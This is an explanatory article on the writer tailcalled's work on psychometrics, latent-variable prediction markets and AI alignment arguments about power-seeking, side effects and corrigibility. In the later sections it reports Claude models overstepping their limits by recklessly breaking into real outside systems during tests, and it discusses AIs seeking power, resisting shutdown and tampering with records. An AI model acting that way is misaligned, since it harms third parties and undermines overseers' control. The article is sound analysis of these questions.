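# tailcalled on latent variables, psychometrics and the foundations of AI alignment

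## What latent variables are, and tailcalled's plan to use them in prediction markets

tailcalled is the pseudonym of a writer who has posted since about 2019 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and who also publishes on Substack. Much of their writing concerns AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want and that stay safe as they grow more capable. tailcalled comes to the subject with the tools of psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement. They have used those tools on personality questionnaires, on forecasting and on the question of what intelligent agents are like.

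### Latent variables, indicators and loadings

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from several observed variables it influences. General intelligence is the usual example. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles, and a psychologist can explain this by assuming that one underlying ability raises all three scores. The scores are called indicators of that ability. Each indicator has a loading, which is the strength of its link to the latent variable. If all the variables are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the loading is the correlation between the indicator and the latent variable.

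Factor analysis goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) gives its basic equation in modern form as X = λθ + ε, where X is the observed score, θ the latent value, λ the loading and ε everything else that affects the score. The method starts from the correlations among many observed variables and looks for a few latent ones that would produce them. It works because the equation has a testable consequence: if the ε terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two observed variables equals the product of their loadings.

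Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. A researcher who sees only these correlations can work out the vocabulary loading. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third cancels the other loadings and leaves the square of the vocabulary loading, which is therefore the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.8. With only the vocabulary and arithmetic tests, the researcher would have a single correlation of 0.56. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would fit it, but so would 0.7 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.56, so the data could not show which test was the better measure.

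Factor analysis suits numerical scores. For yes-or-no answers, psychologists often use item response theory, in which the chance of a yes rises along an S-shaped curve as the latent variable increases. A latent class model replaces the continuous variable with a few discrete types or scenarios, each with its own chance of a yes on each indicator.

Researchers have long disagreed about how seriously to take the inferred quantity. In a lecture for a lifetime award in the field, Revelle called factors "convenient fictions", one way among several to organize a table of correlations. He also noted that nine questions about impulsivity correlated with one another at only 0.11 on average, while answers to the same question several weeks apart correlated at 0.52. Much of what was specific to each question, which a factor leaves out, was therefore stable, so a psychologist who treats it as random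 error throws away information.

tailcalled's own psychometric work often asks whether a single latent variable is enough. Goldenfeld, Wheelwright and Baron-Cohen (2004), in *Cognitive styles sex the brain, compete neurally, and quantify deficits in autism*, described two key dimensions of the mind: empathizing, or understanding and responding to other people's mental states, and systemizing, or analysing things that behave lawfully. In the theory that Simon Baron-Cohen built on this distinction, the two trade off against each other. Men lean toward systemizing and women toward empathizing, and autism lies further along the male direction. If that is right, sex differences and autism differences on a questionnaire should follow the same axis.

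In November 2024 tailcalled published a test of this. They recruited 400 people on the survey site Prolific: 100 non-autistic men, 100 non-autistic women, and 100 autistic people of each sex, half of them diagnosed in childhood and half in adulthood. Respondents rated statements, mostly from Baron-Cohen's questionnaires, on a five-point scale. tailcalled then gave each person an overall score using principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the direction along which the answers vary most. Under a one-dimensional theory, the gap between two groups on any item should equal their gap in the overall score times the item's correlation with that score. The predicted and actual gaps correlated at 0.76 for autistic versus non-autistic respondents and at 0.25 for men versus women.

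Predictions for sex stopped improving at about seven dimensions. In this richer model, men showed more interest in technology and cared less about others' feelings. Autistic respondents were more introverted, more focused on details and more sensitive to sensory stimuli, and had more difficulty in social situations. The theory correctly predicted that autistic women would report more technical interests than other women. Half the sample was autistic, which pulls the first component toward whatever separates autistic people from others and partly explains the 0.76. The low figure for sex is stronger evidence, because the theory implies that the same component should also predict sex differences.

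### Narrow questions and broad ones

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Each contract has resolution criteria for deciding whether the event happened. In *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023), tailcalled started from the problem that these criteria have to be concrete and narrow, while the people who read the prices usually care about something broader. A trader who foresees that a technicality might decide the question will also bet less confidently, which distorts the price for everyone else.

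The mismatch has since grown more expensive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026, Scott Alexander described monthly trading in the billions of dollars and a run of disputes over the wording of market rules. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then disagreed over whether a particular jacket counted as one. After American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, the exchange Polymarket decided that this was not an "invasion" because its rule required an attempt to control territory. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) mentions a contract on the exchange Kalshi about the month's top AI model whose rule named no leaderboard, and predicts that such gaps will disappear as the exchanges mature. Alexander is less hopeful because he thinks nobody can specify every possible state of the world beforehand.

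tailcalled's alternative was to ask several narrow questions about the same broad thing and let people bet on what they have in common. One of their examples was the date at which AI would program better than people. Four markets might track a benchmark, a programming contest, a declaration by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a halving of the number of human software engineers. Suppose their average predicted dates lie five years apart, each with decades of uncertainty. The prices fit a world in which the four events arrive in order at five-year intervals, and they equally fit one in which the events arrive almost at random. In the first world a benchmark result gives warning of everything else, and in the second it means little. The difference lies entirely in the correlations, and separate markets have no prices for those.

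Using several indicators limits the damage from a bad ruling, which would reverse the result of a single contract but only slightly distort a result based on ten indicators. Each indicator still needs clear rules for how it resolves.

### How the market would work

Write X₁ to Xₙ for the indicators and Y for the latent variable. The proposal assumes that once Y is fixed, the indicators are independent of one another, so that their joint distribution factorizes:

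P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∫ P(Y) · P(X₁|Y) · … · P(Xₙ|Y) dY

If Y is a set of discrete scenarios, a sum replaces the integral. Using a latent variable can leave traders with fewer numbers to estimate. An unrestricted distribution over ten yes-or-no questions has 1,023 free parameters, while a model with two scenarios has 21: the probability of one scenario, and the probability of a yes to each question in each scenario.

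tailcalled built a working demo with a continuous Y, using item response theory. Its indicators were hyperinflation by 2030 in Japan, the United States and Ukraine. Y follows a bell curve, and the chance of a yes on each indicator is an S-shaped function of aY + b, where a sets how steeply the chance rises and b how likely a yes is overall. Few users would have a feeling for a and b, so the demo shows them the chance of a yes when Y is high and when it is low. A site that already runs the separate markets would need to store only one new number for each, its standardized loading.

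Traders can make two kinds of bet. Someone with news about the war in Ukraine as a whole can shift or narrow the distribution of Y without caring which cities or treaties are affected. Someone with specialist knowledge can instead change the link between Y and one indicator. On the play-money site Manifold, tailcalled gave the example of a leaked document showing that Russia was determined to hold Crimea whatever else happened. A trader who saw it would raise the chance of Russian control of Crimea in every scenario, which would make control of Crimea a worse indicator of who was winning.

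Nobody ever observes Y, so the market pays out based on the indicators. A trader who changes the joint distribution from P_old to P_new receives ln P_new(x) − ln P_old(x), where x is the pattern of outcomes that occurs. The trader profits if P_new gives x a higher probability than P_old did.

In a made-up example, two scenarios, "going well" and "going badly", are equally likely, and each of three indicators has a 0.8 chance of a yes in the first and 0.2 in the second. Each indicator is therefore priced at 0.5. If the three were independent, the probability of three yeses would be 0.125. Here it is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 0.26. If two indicators resolve yes, the third's price rises from 0.5 to about 0.76. If a trader instead moves "going well" from 0.5 to 0.7 before any indicator resolves, each indicator's price rises to 0.62.

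| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yeses | 0.26 | 0.361 | +0.33 |
| Two yeses (each pattern) | 0.08 | 0.099 | +0.22 |
| One yes (each pattern) | 0.08 | 0.061 | −0.27 |
| No yeses | 0.26 | 0.159 | −0.49 |

The trader can expect to gain about 0.05 if 0.7 is the right probability, and to lose about 0.06 if 0.5 was right. So the rule rewards traders for estimating a scenario's probability honestly, even though no official will ever declare the scenario true or false.

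A bet on a link works the same way. Suppose another trader thinks the third indicator is unrelated to the other two and, starting from the original market, resets its chance of a yes to 0.5 in both scenarios. All three prices stay at 0.5, so three separate markets would offer no way to make this bet. The trader gains 0.75 if the first two indicators agree and the third differs, loses 0.42 if all three agree, and breaks even if the first two disagree.

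Each trader's starting point is the previous trader's end point, so when the payments are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and the sponsor's total cost cannot exceed −ln P_start(x). In the example, this limit is highest, at 2.53, for the patterns that started at 0.08. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of indicators.

tailcalled wanted at least three indicators, for the reason the test scores illustrated, and preferably many more. They proposed a running check on whether there were enough: how fast the expected number of yeses rises with Y, divided by the spread in that number when Y is held fixed. This signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of indicators, and tailcalled suggested keeping it at about 1 or higher.

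### Objections and rivals

A commenter from Manifold expressed "extreme skepticism" under the post. The commenter argued that wars are too complicated for a simple model of indicators, and that ordinary markets together with conditional ones ("if China has a recession, will it invade Taiwan?") would give equally good predictions. They also argued that most of the predictive power would come from people betting on the latent variable by their own judgment, and that the model would add little. tailcalled largely agreed, replying that a structure of conditional markets would do better if the goal were to compute the probability of Y automatically from the indicators. They explained that the links to the indicators are there so that the market can score people's own forecasts of Y when Y has no objective definition.

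This reply drops any claim of better forecasts on questions with clear answers, and the case now depends on how much people want scored forecasts on vague questions. No experiment has settled whether those forecasts would be any good.

Another reader asked what fixes the meaning of Y. One trader might read it as "Ukraine does well" and another as "Russia does well", and they would make opposite bets on every link. tailcalled accepted that the title has no effect on the mathematics. Y means whatever the indicators have in common, and reversing its direction throughout leaves every score unchanged. They proposed fixing the direction of one reference indicator, which is enough when Y has a single dimension. It is not enough with several dimensions, because the axes can rotate continuously, but tailcalled knew of no good interface for that case anyway.

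A third commenter asked why a special market was needed, since an analyst could fit a latent variable model to ordinary predictions afterwards. tailcalled doubted that this would work, because cautious bettors stop before the price reaches what they believe, so prices are a poor record of beliefs. In the original design, tailcalled had assumed that a bet on one indicator's ordinary market could pass straight into the latent model. The same exchange showed that the two were not equivalent, and tailcalled came to prefer separate records for the two markets, with automated traders closing any gap between them.

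The broadest alternative is the combinatorial market, where people can bet on any combination of events through one large network of probabilities. tailcalled granted that it is more general and could include latent variables as a special case, but preferred the smaller design because it is easier to use and, they thought, would provide much of the value. A commenter pointed out that in at least one combinatorial system, traders own shares in the latent variable itself. One trader could reverse the variable's meaning, adjust all the links to match, and make another trader's shares nearly worthless without changing the forecasts for real events. Scoring traders only on the indicators avoids this problem.

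Work on joint bets has continued without latent variables. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana (2026) observed that existing designs still work best for single events, and proposed an automated market maker for parlays, which are bets that several events will all happen. The market maker keeps one coherent distribution built from pairwise relations between events, and Rana tested it on historical Kalshi data. Ten events have 45 pairs, while a single latent variable needs only ten loadings. The pairwise model can therefore capture relations that one factor misses, but it doesn't price the broad question behind the events.

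*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) goes further and doesn't use outcomes at all. Its market stops at random after one of the forecasts, and most participants are paid according to how closely their forecasts match the last one, whose author has seen all the earlier forecasts. This lets the market handle questions with no usable indicators. tailcalled's design needs indicators, but its payments still depend on events in the world.

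In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) cited tailcalled's proposal as a partial approach to the larger problem of betting on claims that may never be directly confirmed. One such claim is "Bob committed the crime", which bears on whether evidence will turn up and whether office supplies will go missing if someone hires Bob. They treat such a claim as a useful fiction that summarizes correlated facts, which is close to Revelle's view of factors, though they mean it as a recommendation. A complete solution would also have to decide which latent variables should exist, a choice tailcalled's design leaves to whoever creates the market. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh remark that a market able to make that choice would serve essentially the same function as an intelligent agent.

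### What became of the proposal

tailcalled changed their mind about the model soon after publishing. The post favored a continuous latent variable, partly because discrete scenarios raise an awkward question about who writes the list: a trader who expects a stalemate has nowhere to go if the only options are victory for one side or the other. In the comments they moved toward latent classes, which are easier to explain and to build an interface for. They had offered free code and up to $10,000 to get the idea implemented.

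By the time LessWrong reviewed its 2023 posts, tailcalled had become less enthusiastic about the idea. In their self-review, they still called latent variable markets "the major next step" for people who want better Bayesian forecasting, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. But they had come to reject Bayesianism and to think that tracing outcomes to their root causes matters more than predicting them. Another reviewer praised the post as real progress but said they didn't fully understand it. They warned that complicated bets would deter people when many ordinary questions attract only a few dozen predictions. The *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025, ranked the post 128th.

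No major platform appears to have adopted the design by late 2026. tailcalled opened a question on Manifold about whether the site would add latent variables by the start of 2025, and shortly before the deadline it stood at 13%. Platforms have more commercial incentive to focus on other markets, such as sports, which Alexander put at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. He also noted that many of the most important questions are distant, conditional or hard to resolve.

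The closest equivalent to tailcalled's plan now in use is a set of indexes on the forecasting site Metaculus, which cover the spread of AI, threats to American democracy and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* combines eight questions that participants chose at a workshop in November 2024, each with a fixed weight. *Announcing Indexes* (2025) allows the weights to be based on a formal measure of each question's value or to be entirely "vibes-based". These indexes address tailcalled's original complaint that narrow questions miss the broad one, but they leave out the correlations between outcomes. A weighted average of eight forecasts is the same whether the outcomes are closely correlated or unrelated.

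## tailcalled's arguments on power-seeking, side effects and consequentialism

Psychologists infer general intelligence from the positive correlations between scores on different tests. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) asked why such a general ability can exist. They answered that different problems contain the same steps, which they called common subtasks. From this they argued that the same thing makes an advanced AI both useful and dangerous.

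### Common subtasks and the case for wanting power-seeking

The argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. This holds even for a test with questions like 2 + 2 and 3 × 2, because a possible task can use any rule for scoring answers. For every rule that awards a point for a correct answer, another deducts one. Averaged over both, a program that does the arithmetic scores zero, and so does one that writes down random numbers.

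The real world doesn't present these tasks equally often. If nine situations in ten reward correct sums and the tenth penalizes them, the arithmetic program averages 0.8 points per question. So an algorithm can be generally useful only because real tasks overlap. tailcalled reasoned that if every goal needed its own algorithm, general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense.

The same overlap produces instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Many plans involve gaining or keeping power, if power includes resources such as money and computers, so a system that is good at carrying out many kinds of plan will be good at getting power. People will also want such a system, since an AI that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. tailcalled added that a police state would want an AI that could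 dissolve rebellious social networks. They concluded that people want AI to seek power but lack a way to direct it toward what they want without harmful side effects.

The post also has an account of how AI progresses. On paper the ideal agent is simple:

π = argmaxₚ E[u | do(p)]

The agent adopts the policy p with the highest expected utility u. Nobody can compute the maximum or the expectation for the real world, so researchers look for algorithms that handle recurring pieces of the problem. Image-recognition networks exploit the way light behaves, and training on internet text works because that text correlates with the rest of reality. Even if intelligence has no simple core, tailcalled thought, researchers could reach general intelligence by accumulating "tons of little tricks".

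tailcalled counted such algorithms as instrumentally convergent too. When they made the same claim in another thread, a reader objected that the term normally refers to goals and that shared methods of reasoning are a different matter. tailcalled accepted that people usually make this distinction but kept the wider sense. The distinction affects the conclusion, though. Matrix multiplication is useful in countless tasks and acquires nothing, so the value of shared methods doesn't show that a useful AI must gather resources. The example of earning money supports that claim better.

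Most of the replies were friendly. leogao agreed that AGI is dangerous "for exactly the same reason why it is useful" and expected most attempts to avoid instrumental convergence to fail because they would also remove its usefulness. leogao said less general systems might be an exception if they turned out to be surprisingly effective, but wouldn't bet on it.

Erik Jenner accepted that an AI needs some power to do impressive work but denied that this justifies unlimited power. An AI asked to build working nanotechnology needs laboratories and computers. It could slightly raise its chance of success by killing everyone who might interfere, but its users don't need that extra margin. People also want the AI to let them switch it off. Jenner therefore favored working both on aligning powerful systems and on getting the same tasks done with systems that seek less power.

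tailcalled replied that "limiting power-seeking" is a poor guide to a solution because it is purely negative, and what it negates is something people often want. Researchers should work out which kinds of power-seeking they object to. tailcalled also pointed out that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, need not involve having little power. An AI could build up vast infrastructure and voluntarily refrain from using it against the people it answers to. Jenner's point survives this reply, because a limit on power can be worth having even if it is a bad starting point for research. An AI with vast infrastructure is safe only as long as it keeps holding back, and by 2025 tailcalled was giving reasons to doubt that developers could ensure this.

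Logan Zoellner instead disputed the premise, arguing that the no-free-lunch theorems apply only to a world at maximum entropy, with no order to exploit. The actual world is orderly, Zoellner said, so an agent that favors simple explanations will do well in it. Zoellner's model was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives simpler ones more weight. Zoellner argued that although playing Go and factoring large integers have no subgoals in common, an algorithm that assumes simplicity would do better across the two tasks than one that doesn't.

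tailcalled answered that "maximum entropy" is mostly another way of saying that there are no common tasks. Go is full of common subtasks: games start from the same empty board, and patterns such as the "ladder" recur in many positions. Factoring has none of these, so the theory predicts that people will use separate algorithms for the two problems, which they do. What the problems do share is a need for computing power, and people use computers for both. As for AIXI, tailcalled expected it to lose to a program that identifies the task and then runs the right specialist method.

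That last program exists only after somebody has found both specialist methods, and a learner may find them by preferring simplicity. Zoellner's explanation therefore accounts better for learning in an unfamiliar domain. It does not address why capable systems would seek power, which is what tailcalled wanted to explain.

A formal result in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) comes close to tailcalled's premise. The paper models mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Its framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, which is how common subtasks would come to shape a general system. However, the paper's example of such a strategy is seeking reward, which is different from gathering resources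 and is not something users want. tailcalled had moved from "commonly useful" to "wanted", but the example shows that a strategy can help a model score well throughout its training and be of no use to anyone else.

### Side effects and the Rubik's cube

An AI that pursues a goal powerfully may change many other things too. LessWrong's *Impact Regularization*, the forum's index page on the subject, gives the example of an AI that gets more reward the sooner it crosses a room, so it sprints across and makes a huge mess. The usual proposal is to penalize the AI for its impact on the world, which requires a definition of impact that a computer can apply.

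On 1 December 2023 tailcalled asked whether some of this restraint might arise on its own, and called the possibility natural impact regularization. They imagined a search procedure that reaches a large goal by calling itself on smaller ones. If its solution to one subgoal changes too much, it ruins the others. For example, turning one face of a Rubik's cube moves eight pieces. Near the end of the puzzle a single turn is useless by itself, so solvers use sequences such as one of eight moves that cycles three corners and leaves the other 17 movable pieces in place. A procedure that put three corners right but scrambled the rest would not help solve the cube.

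This changed tailcalled's view of what a capable agent looks for. They had imagined it seeking raw power to force through large changes, but now thought it would often have an incentive to find precise methods, which use a lot of information to make a narrow change. They later applied a similar idea to society, claiming that "everything is alignment-constrained, nothing is capabilities-constrained". For example, killing cancer cells in a dish proves little about a drug, since a gun would kill them too, and the hard part of medicine is hitting only the target. tailcalled saw one complication for the theory, which is that an agent can attend to only so much at once and will sometimes find blunt control easier.

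One person who answered the question agreed that effects tend to stay local, and linked this to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind converge on the same high-level concepts. In their view, the world divides into subsystems, and a change in one rarely matters much in the next. But they rejected the preference for precision, because a plan that achieves a lot through a small, exact intervention fails if any prediction along the way is wrong. An agent with more resources can respond to surprises, so uncertainty gives it a reason to accumulate resources. RogerDearnaley thought uncertainty would instead make a sufficiently smart agent cautious about large changes, because they take it into conditions where its predictions are less reliable.

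Another commenter observed that an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some future moment might find it elegant to pave the world over, because a paved world is easier to reason about, whereas an agent that cares about the whole course of history would count the paving as damage. tailcalled doubted that this would be enough to prevent the paving, and took the example to show that natural impact regularization is not the same as safety. They had already conceded in their question that such regularization still permits any side effect that doesn't interfere with what the AI is doing.

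This is a large concession. A Rubik's cube solver has a reason to protect every piece because every piece is part of the goal, but an AI has that kind of reason to protect people and their property only where its plan needs them intact.

Events in 2026 provided a rough test of these arguments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal what they did.

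The models' skill at the task clearly didn't keep the effects within the test. This counts against any strong form of natural impact regularization but fits the weak form that tailcalled defended, since harming strangers' systems doesn't necessarily get in the way of the task. The incidents also resemble the problem tailcalled described in 2022, because a cybersecurity test requires the ability to break into computers, and the models used that ability on the wrong ones. They are weak evidence about power-seeking, because Anthropic described models recklessly pursuing assigned tasks, which is different from gathering power for later use. The false instructions also matter, since a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation has less reason to be careful.

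### Consequentialism, virtue and corrigibility

In this debate, consequentialism means choosing the action with the best predicted outcome, rather than the moral theory. In 2022 tailcalled saw "good reasons to expect consequentialism to be pervasive", arguing that reality contains many small problems that an agent can observe, model and search for solutions to, and that this approach works wherever the agent's model is accurate enough.

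By 2025 tailcalled had come to reject many alignment researchers' fear of consequentialism. They wrote in a comment that the whole field of alignment rests on the belief that consequentialism is an extremely powerful, hard-to-align way of converting intelligence into agency, and called this belief "basically wrong" and the field "all fake". Defenders of the belief appeal to coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices avoid certain contradictions, such as circular preferences, behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. tailcalled replied that a system can be approximately coherent without being agentic at all, as with a stone, which makes no contradictory choices.

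The two positions are partly compatible. Agents might use consequentialist reasoning everywhere for small problems without gaining much control over the world, and tailcalled's later theory that agency depends on flows of energy and other limited resources suggests this. But in the 2022 post, tailcalled also claimed that just about any highly capable system would be good at getting power, and the comment gives no reason to drop that claim. The comment removes one justification for the fear but leaves open whether competition or training could still produce dangerous optimizers.

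*Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents* is a 2025 LessWrong discussion of whether an AI motivated by virtues, such as being a loyal friend, would still try to take over the world. The person who posed the question imagined an agent that reasons about outcomes in an inner loop while an outer loop tries to embody the virtues. tailcalled said they had "tried a lot" to find a convincing alternative to consequentialism for turning intelligence into agency, and had failed.

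The difficulty, as tailcalled saw it, is that a virtue resembles a procedure more than a goal. The direct way to program a loyal friend is to list the situations a friend might meet and write code for each. Such a program has no pressure toward instrumental convergence, because the programmer specifies every behavior separately and can add any exception. But the work grows with the number of situations. By contrast, a chess program that searches ahead uses a table of piece values that affects its play in almost every position without dictating any particular move. Consequentialism gets its generality in the same way, and they knew of no equivalent for virtue.

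tailcalled's arguments show that some virtues are hard to restate as goals. Suppose an agent should report events honestly, so that a log entry y always equals some function f(x) of an event x. If its programmer instead tells it to minimize the difference between f(x) and y, it can succeed by tampering with the event so that f(x) matches y, an option that an agent that just copies f(x) into y doesn't have.

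Another participant objected that virtue ethics has always included practical wisdom, which involves foreseeing consequences, and that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. tailcalled agreed that a procedure can include a step that predicts consequences, but denied that this makes it a utility function. They offered a hypothetical in which true virtue consists of eating ice cream. An agent that isn't very smart will sometimes take money instead by mistake, and an observer who infers its utility function from its choices will conclude that it ranks money higher. If the agent becomes smarter and stops making the mistake, it scores worse on the inferred function. The function therefore describes the agent's errors along with its virtue, so it can't define virtue. This answers the objection but doesn't supply the algorithm that tailcalled repeatedly asked for and never received.

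Another commenter thought that virtue-driven agents as capable as people would still converge on the usual subgoals, though perhaps less strongly. They cited tailcalled's own 2022 thesis that instrumental convergence is why general intelligence works at all. Someone also reported that ChatGPT had refused to utter a racial slur in a hypothetical case where doing so would save millions of lives. It gave the opposite answer in a second run, so the evidence is thin. Still, nobody wrote ChatGPT's response to that case by hand, and it wasn't obviously searching for the best outcome either. A system trained on human behavior may be a third possibility besides the two tailcalled considers, hand-written rules and consequentialism.

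tailcalled was no more hopeful about corrigibility when an AI has enemies. A general way to make an AI corrigible is to make it eager to follow anything that looks like an instruction. The same eagerness exposes it to anyone who can put an instruction in front of it, which is a serious flaw in an AI that drives a car, moves money or controls a military drone. Developers can train it to obey its creators and ignore strangers, but a determined attacker will look for the cases that the training missed. tailcalled also asked for one example of a person who chooses to be corrigible to somebody with far less expertise on whom they don't depend for resources or information. Another commenter suggested a good parent who listens to a child's dreams, and a leader who could become a dictator but follows the majority. tailcalled asked for more detail on both. They thought an AI that relied on a wider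 network for supplies and intelligence could be corrigible to its commander, as a soldier is, but expected the commander to be another AI.

tailcalled had a similar doubt about homeostatic agents, which have several drives that switch on when something is out of balance and off when balance is restored. One LessWrong writer preferred such agents to maximizers because their betrayals would be predictable. A thirsty agent may fight over water, while a maximizer might turn on a partner after decades for 0.01% more paperclips. tailcalled replied that an adversary can use this predictability to list the agent's weaknesses and manipulate whatever it is trying to keep in balance. tailcalled's example was an AI that protects a person's social circle from bots that befriend people and feed them propaganda. The AI could do too little and let the bots through, or do too much and make the person paranoid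 about outsiders.

The writer pointed out that an opponent can also exploit any gap between a maximizer's model and the real world. tailcalled answered that the important difference was between bounded and unbounded agents, and that even a giant stack of heuristics could act like an unbounded consequentialist. This argument gives conflict as a reason for people to build dangerous optimizers, and it doesn't depend on coherence theorems. It is hard to reconcile with tailcalled's later dismissal of the fear as basically wrong.

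### Forecasts about AI

In a list of predictions on LessWrong, tailcalled wrote that people would abandon AI because of "bad karma". AI would still be useful as a more flexible interface to text, they wrote, but its abilities would amount to a "bag of heuristics" that would be inadequate for important matters because knowledgeable people would decline to add to it. They also predicted that AI would never reach human level, because it lacks consciousness and because people would prefer not to use it. tailcalled had once designed a market to score forecasts on vague questions, but they refused to give probabilities for these predictions or make them precise enough to score.

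They later hedged, saying that events could go many other ways and that it was safer to call the predictions of futurists and rationalists "all wrong" than to trust any one of their own. In 2025 they made a rough calculation in reply to a question whose premises they didn't believe. If AI can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every seven months, the task length would reach 3.5 billion years, the age of life on Earth, after about 45 doublings. That would take 26 years and put superalignment, the alignment of AI that is smarter than people, in 2051. tailcalled called the extrapolation questionable and thought it understated the difficulty.

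By December 2026, the forecasts about important matters and people's reluctance to use AI had proved wrong. More than a billion people use AI, and in November it played a key role in proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The claim that AI will never reach human level has no deadline, so the passing of a date can't refute it. But tailcalled argued in 2022 that enough little tricks could add up to general intelligence, so calling AI a bag of heuristics was never a reason to expect a low limit on its abilities. The forecast depended on people no longer adding tricks, but they continued to add them.

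## Why a few large causes may matter more than statistics suggest

tailcalled's later views on agents grew out of a criticism of statistics. tailcalled published it in seven posts between 7 and 13 August 2024, as a sequence called *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals*, or LDSL. It opened with a list of puzzles. tailcalled, in *Some epistemological conundrums*, asked why people demand an explanation for one outlier when a model fits most cases, why they look for "the" cause of something that has many, and why so many find factor analysis superficial. They gave a statistician's reasons for dismissing each complaint, then announced that their new model took the side of the people complaining.

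### How large causes arise and spread

Poor sleep and anxiety tend to occur together, and psychometricians explain this in two standard ways. In a latent variable model, one underlying problem produces both. In a network model, the symptoms act on each other, so bad sleep makes people anxious and anxiety keeps them awake. Clinicians often work as if the network model were right and try to stabilize a patient's sleep directly. The same approach would not work against global warming, because nobody could stop it by freezing ice and shipping it where it is needed. tailcalled combined the two models by viewing reality as a network of variables that influence each other, in which the few that influence many others in a similar way behave like latent variables.

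Influences in such a network can combine by addition or by multiplication. A cup of tea and a fireplace can each warm a cold person without the other, so their effects add (X := Y + Z). A business needs both a skilled entrepreneur and a market opportunity, so their effects multiply (X := Y * Z), and if either is close to zero, the business's success is too.

Multiplying factors produces more extreme values than adding them. Take ten independent factors, each equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. Their sum always lies between 5 and 20, but their product can be anything from about 0.001 to 1,024. All ten factors are 2 in only one of the 1,024 equally likely combinations, yet that combination accounts for 11% of the sum of all the products. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so with many independent factors it roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the product roughly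 lognormal.

tailcalled's claim is that rare, very large quantities arise this way (the "sparse lognormals") and then affect the rest of the world mostly by addition (the "linear diffusion"). Their main example was an epidemic. New infections depend on the number of infected people multiplied by the number of uninfected people they can reach. If each case infects 0.9 others, 100 cases dwindle to less than one after 50 rounds. If each infects 1.1 others, and uninfected people remain plentiful, the same 100 cases lead to about 11,700 in the fiftieth round. Most germs never cross that threshold, which is why epidemics are rare. The missed work and the deaths that follow are simply proportional to the number of people infected, and they don't make the disease spread any faster.

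Occasionally, an effect that is spreading additively enters another multiplicative process and either dies out or grows explosively. tailcalled compared this to thermodynamics, in which concentrated energy tends to disperse and any new concentration has to draw on an older one. They described the two as closely related but did not derive the model from physics.

Software optimization is an example of this model. Suppose a badly written step takes a millisecond when it could take a microsecond. If the program runs the step once, nobody will notice. Running it on 10,000 items takes 10 seconds, and running it on the 10,000-by-10,000 grid of all their pairs takes 100,000 seconds, more than a day. If one program contains all three cases, the grid accounts for 99.99% of the running time, and speeding up anything else saves almost no time. Programmers therefore measure where the time goes before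 they optimize. tailcalled thought that problems and opportunities in life are usually like this too. They were responding to Scott Alexander, who had used the opposite model, the thousands of tiny influences in genetics, as a metaphor for life in general.

### What logarithms hide

Data with a few enormous values are hard to analyze because outliers make short-term averages jump and can distort regressions. A common remedy is to take logarithms, which makes errors relative, so predicting 10 when the answer is 20 counts as a worse mistake than predicting 110 when the answer is 120. tailcalled objected that this remedy removes the outsized influence of the largest values, which is what an analyst most needs to see.

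Measuring variance on a logarithmic scale can hide how much of a total comes from the largest cases. If a quantity is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% of cases are each more than 100 times the median and together hold about 37% of the total, but they contribute only about 7% of the variance in the logarithm. The bottom 1% hold less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, yet they contribute just as much variance, because the logarithmic scale treats unusually small and unusually large cases alike.

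tailcalled also worked out how visible a subgroup would be in such an analysis. If N members of a group each exceed the normal level X₀ by an amount β, and the noise on the logarithmic scale has a standard deviation of s, then

signal ≈ ln(1 + β/X₀) · √N / s

whereas the group's real importance is closer to βN. Ten thousand cases that are each 10% above normal give a signal of 9.5/s and add 1,000 times the normal level in total. One case that exceeds the normal level by 10,000 times that level gives a signal of 9.2/s and adds ten times as much. An analyst who ranks groups by how clearly they stand out will put the less important one first. With hundreds of thousands of possible groups, tailcalled argued, the analyst will find a great many trivial ones before reaching those that matter.

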